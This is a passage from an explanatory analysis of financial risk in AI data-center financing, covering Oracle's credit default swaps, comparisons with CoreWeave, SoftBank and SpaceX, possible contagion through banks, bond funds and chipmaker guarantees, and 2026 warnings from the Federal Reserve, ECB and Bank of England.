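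Swap prices also rose across the industry. On 27 July, the price of insuring Nvidia's debt jumped by about 14 basis points during trading, to about 82. Nvidia was reportedly discussing a guarantee for about $250 billion of financing so that OpenAI could secure computing at a site in Ohio. Swap prices for Oracle, SpaceX, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Broadcom had recently reached record highs.

The other companies' record swap prices are less alarming than Oracle's. Nvidia's swaps also reached a record in October, but investors had been trading them actively for less than a year, whereas Oracle's July price was its highest in 18 years. The formula used for Oracle gives Nvidia a 7 percent chance of default within five years at a price of 82 basis points, and that overstates the risk. Still, the records show that lenders had begun to charge more even to companies with little debt.

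The risk from shared customers is harder for the optimists to dismiss. Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, sums it up as "Different deals, same customer." Steven Kohlenstein, a bond manager at T. Rowe Price, which holds Oracle bonds, similarly explained why owning many different bonds may not protect investors. A fund could own bonds from a cloud company, a chip company and a data center landlord, and all three could lose value if OpenAI ordered less.

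### Closer comparisons

Alphabet and Microsoft are the natural comparison for Oracle's business, but companies that rely on outside money are a better comparison for its financing. The next table uses the same formula and 40 percent recovery rate as before, so the last column again overstates the risk.

| Company | Swap price (basis points) | Date | Implied chance of default in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
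| SpaceX | 296 | 25 November | 22% |
| Oracle | 377 | 25 November | 27% |
| SoftBank | 424 | Mid-October | 30% |
| CoreWeave | 1,314 | 25 November | 67% |

Oracle is in the middle of this group. CoreWeave loses money, owes nearly $50 billion and has no software business to fall back on. Its bonds due in 2032 were trading at 77 cents on the dollar in mid-October, according to KSL's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*. On 14 October, CoreWeave's shares fell 15 percent, Oracle's swaps rose 26 basis points to 288, and SoftBank's rose 24 basis points. Investors seem to treat these companies as related risks, although one day's prices cannot show that CoreWeave caused the other moves.

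Oracle is an imperfect test of whether borrowing to build AI data centers pays. It could meet all its debts partly with profits from its database software, so its success would be weak evidence about CoreWeave's chances. It could also fail because its buildings were late or because it relied on OpenAI, and a company with many customers and sites finished on time might still do well.

The prices Oracle gets when customer contracts end are much better evidence about the whole industry than a delayed gas pipeline in New Mexico is. Other companies rent out the same Nvidia chips, so a fall in rental prices would hurt them too.

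### How trouble at Oracle could spread

**Banks.** Lenders have provided nearly $80 billion for Oracle's sites in Texas, Wisconsin, New Mexico and Michigan. If all of these loans fell to 90 cents on the dollar, roughly the price of the New Mexico loan, the loss would be:

$80 billion × 10 percent = $8 billion

Dozens of banks and other investors would share that loss. It is small next to the nearly $1 trillion that the largest US bank groups have at risk with technology companies, data center developers, private lenders and utilities. The banks would have a much bigger problem if the rest lost value at the same time.

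New lending is more likely to fall first, as it did in the spring, when banks' limits on Oracle pushed some developers toward Microsoft. This hurts Oracle but can help a stronger rival get a site.

When news of the New Mexico notice broke on 24 September, notes that depend on Oracle's future rent at other data centers fell and then partly recovered. A problem at one site can therefore raise borrowing costs at others with the same tenant. But the price moves Peck described were in notes tied to Oracle, so they aren't evidence that trouble spreads to buildings leased by Microsoft or Meta.

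High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of data center debt. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned that such opaque arrangements can make a selloff worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides." Investors who cannot tell which funds own Oracle-related debt may sell all the funds. The partial recovery on 24 September suggests that investors could still tell which funds owned it that day.

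If downgrades to junk pushed Oracle's $117 billion of debt out of Bloomberg's investment-grade index, junk-bond buyers might sell other companies' bonds to make room for it, raising borrowing costs for businesses unconnected to AI. The junk market was already under strain in October, when the extra yield on its weakest bonds approached 10 percentage points.

Some suppliers to AI builders are also their investors or customers. Nvidia sells chips to Oracle, rents computing from it and owns part of OpenAI. If OpenAI cut its orders, Nvidia could lose sales and the value of its stake would fall. Any guarantee it had given OpenAI's lenders could add to the loss. Chipmakers also guarantee the future value of chips that smaller companies use as collateral. If a chipmaker guarantees that $100 million of chips will still be worth $40 million after four years, and they then sell for only $15 million,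 it owes the lender $25 million. It would probably have to pay when cheap used chips were also hurting its sales of new ones.

The same links make demand look stronger during a boom. A chipmaker that lends a customer money to buy its chips reports a sale that depends partly on its own lending. Alphabet and Amazon have also reported profits from increases in the value of their stakes in Anthropic, according to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). These profits could reverse even if neither company lost a cloud customer.

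### What central banks have said

In November 2026, three central banks published estimates of what the big AI companies have promised to pay:

| Central bank | Estimate | What it includes | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | More than $3 trillion | Leases not yet begun, purchase contracts and guarantees | Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle |
| European Central Bank (ECB) | More than $4 trillion | Commitments not on the balance sheet | The same seven and Anthropic |
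| Bank of England | Just over $4 trillion | Existing debt as well as leases, purchase commitments and guarantees | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, SpaceX |

In *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, Faisal (2026) lists the companies in the Bank of England's estimate and notes that the figure is not a forecast of losses. Companies will pay much of the money over many years and receive buildings, chips or computing in return. The totals may also count some projects twice. For example, they could include both Meta's contract to rent computing from Oracle and Oracle's lease on the building.

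The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to another. The Bank expected the big cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total, and thought the industry's needs would grow again in 2027. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat to Financial* (2026) reported that the industry, including chipmakers and data center operators, was borrowing more than the British government.

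The Bank also said that spillovers between markets had been limited so far and that the British financial system had been resilient. The Federal Reserve likewise called the American banking system sound.

The ECB made the harshest comparison, to the dotcom and subprime bubbles. Its economists pointed to debt-like commitments that don't appear on balance sheets, loans that outlast the assets they paid for, and credit ratings that bond investors may not believe. Oracle fits much of this description, because its leases run longer than its customer contracts and credit default swaps on its debt cost far more than its rating would suggest.

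But hidden debts came to light differently in the subprime crisis. In December 2007, Citigroup said it would take $49 billion of assets from off-balance-sheet funds onto its own books to avoid downgrades and forced sales. Oracle's leases move onto its balance sheet one building at a time, and it discloses the total in its filings beforehand. The ECB itself expects AI debts to appear "gradually" if earnings disappoint. A sudden problem is more likely where developers have short bank loans on buildings with long leases, because they will have to refinance when the loans come due, whatever the market conditions.

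Euro area banks have little direct exposure to a fall in AI-related assets but could lose money through their links with investment funds and other lenders, according to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026). The ECB's president, Lagarde (2026), told members of the European Parliament on 6 November that bond sales by the big cloud companies had raised those companies' borrowing costs. She said the effects on similar European corporate bonds had been small and temporary, with no significant effect on government bond yields.

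Official concern had grown during the year. In January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) wrote in *Financing the AI boom*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate", but that the boom could last only if AI companies met high earnings expectations. In the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's small surveys of market contacts, the share naming AI as a leading risk to the financial system rose sharply, from 10 of 20 in the spring to 20 of 23 in the autumn.

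### What would change each side's mind

So far, bad news about OpenAI and Nvidia has affected more companies than bad news about Oracle has. The notice in New Mexico mainly moved the price of debt connected to Oracle. The report of Nvidia's guarantee came when swaps on much of the industry were at record levels, and the December news of OpenAI's flat sales hurt shares of Oracle and other technology companies the same day. But Oracle has not missed a payment, so nobody has seen how lenders would react to a more serious problem.

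The case for treating Oracle as an exception would weaken if companies with little debt started to have the same difficulties. For example, Alphabet's free cash flow might stay negative for several years while its debt climbed, or lenders might refuse to offer acceptable terms for financing a site leased by Microsoft. A fall of 25 percent or more in AI chip rental prices at several companies, not only Oracle, would be stronger evidence still. At the illustrative site, a discount of that size kept Oracle from recovering the cost of its chips within their expected life.

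Oracle would no longer look like an early sign of trouble for other AI builders if its credit got worse while they kept borrowing cheaply and filling their data centers at good prices. A large cut in OpenAI's orders would be the most informative test. If other customers took the capacity at close to the original price, OpenAI's weakness would be mostly a problem for OpenAI and its investors, and Oracle's lenders would face less risk than the swap price implies.
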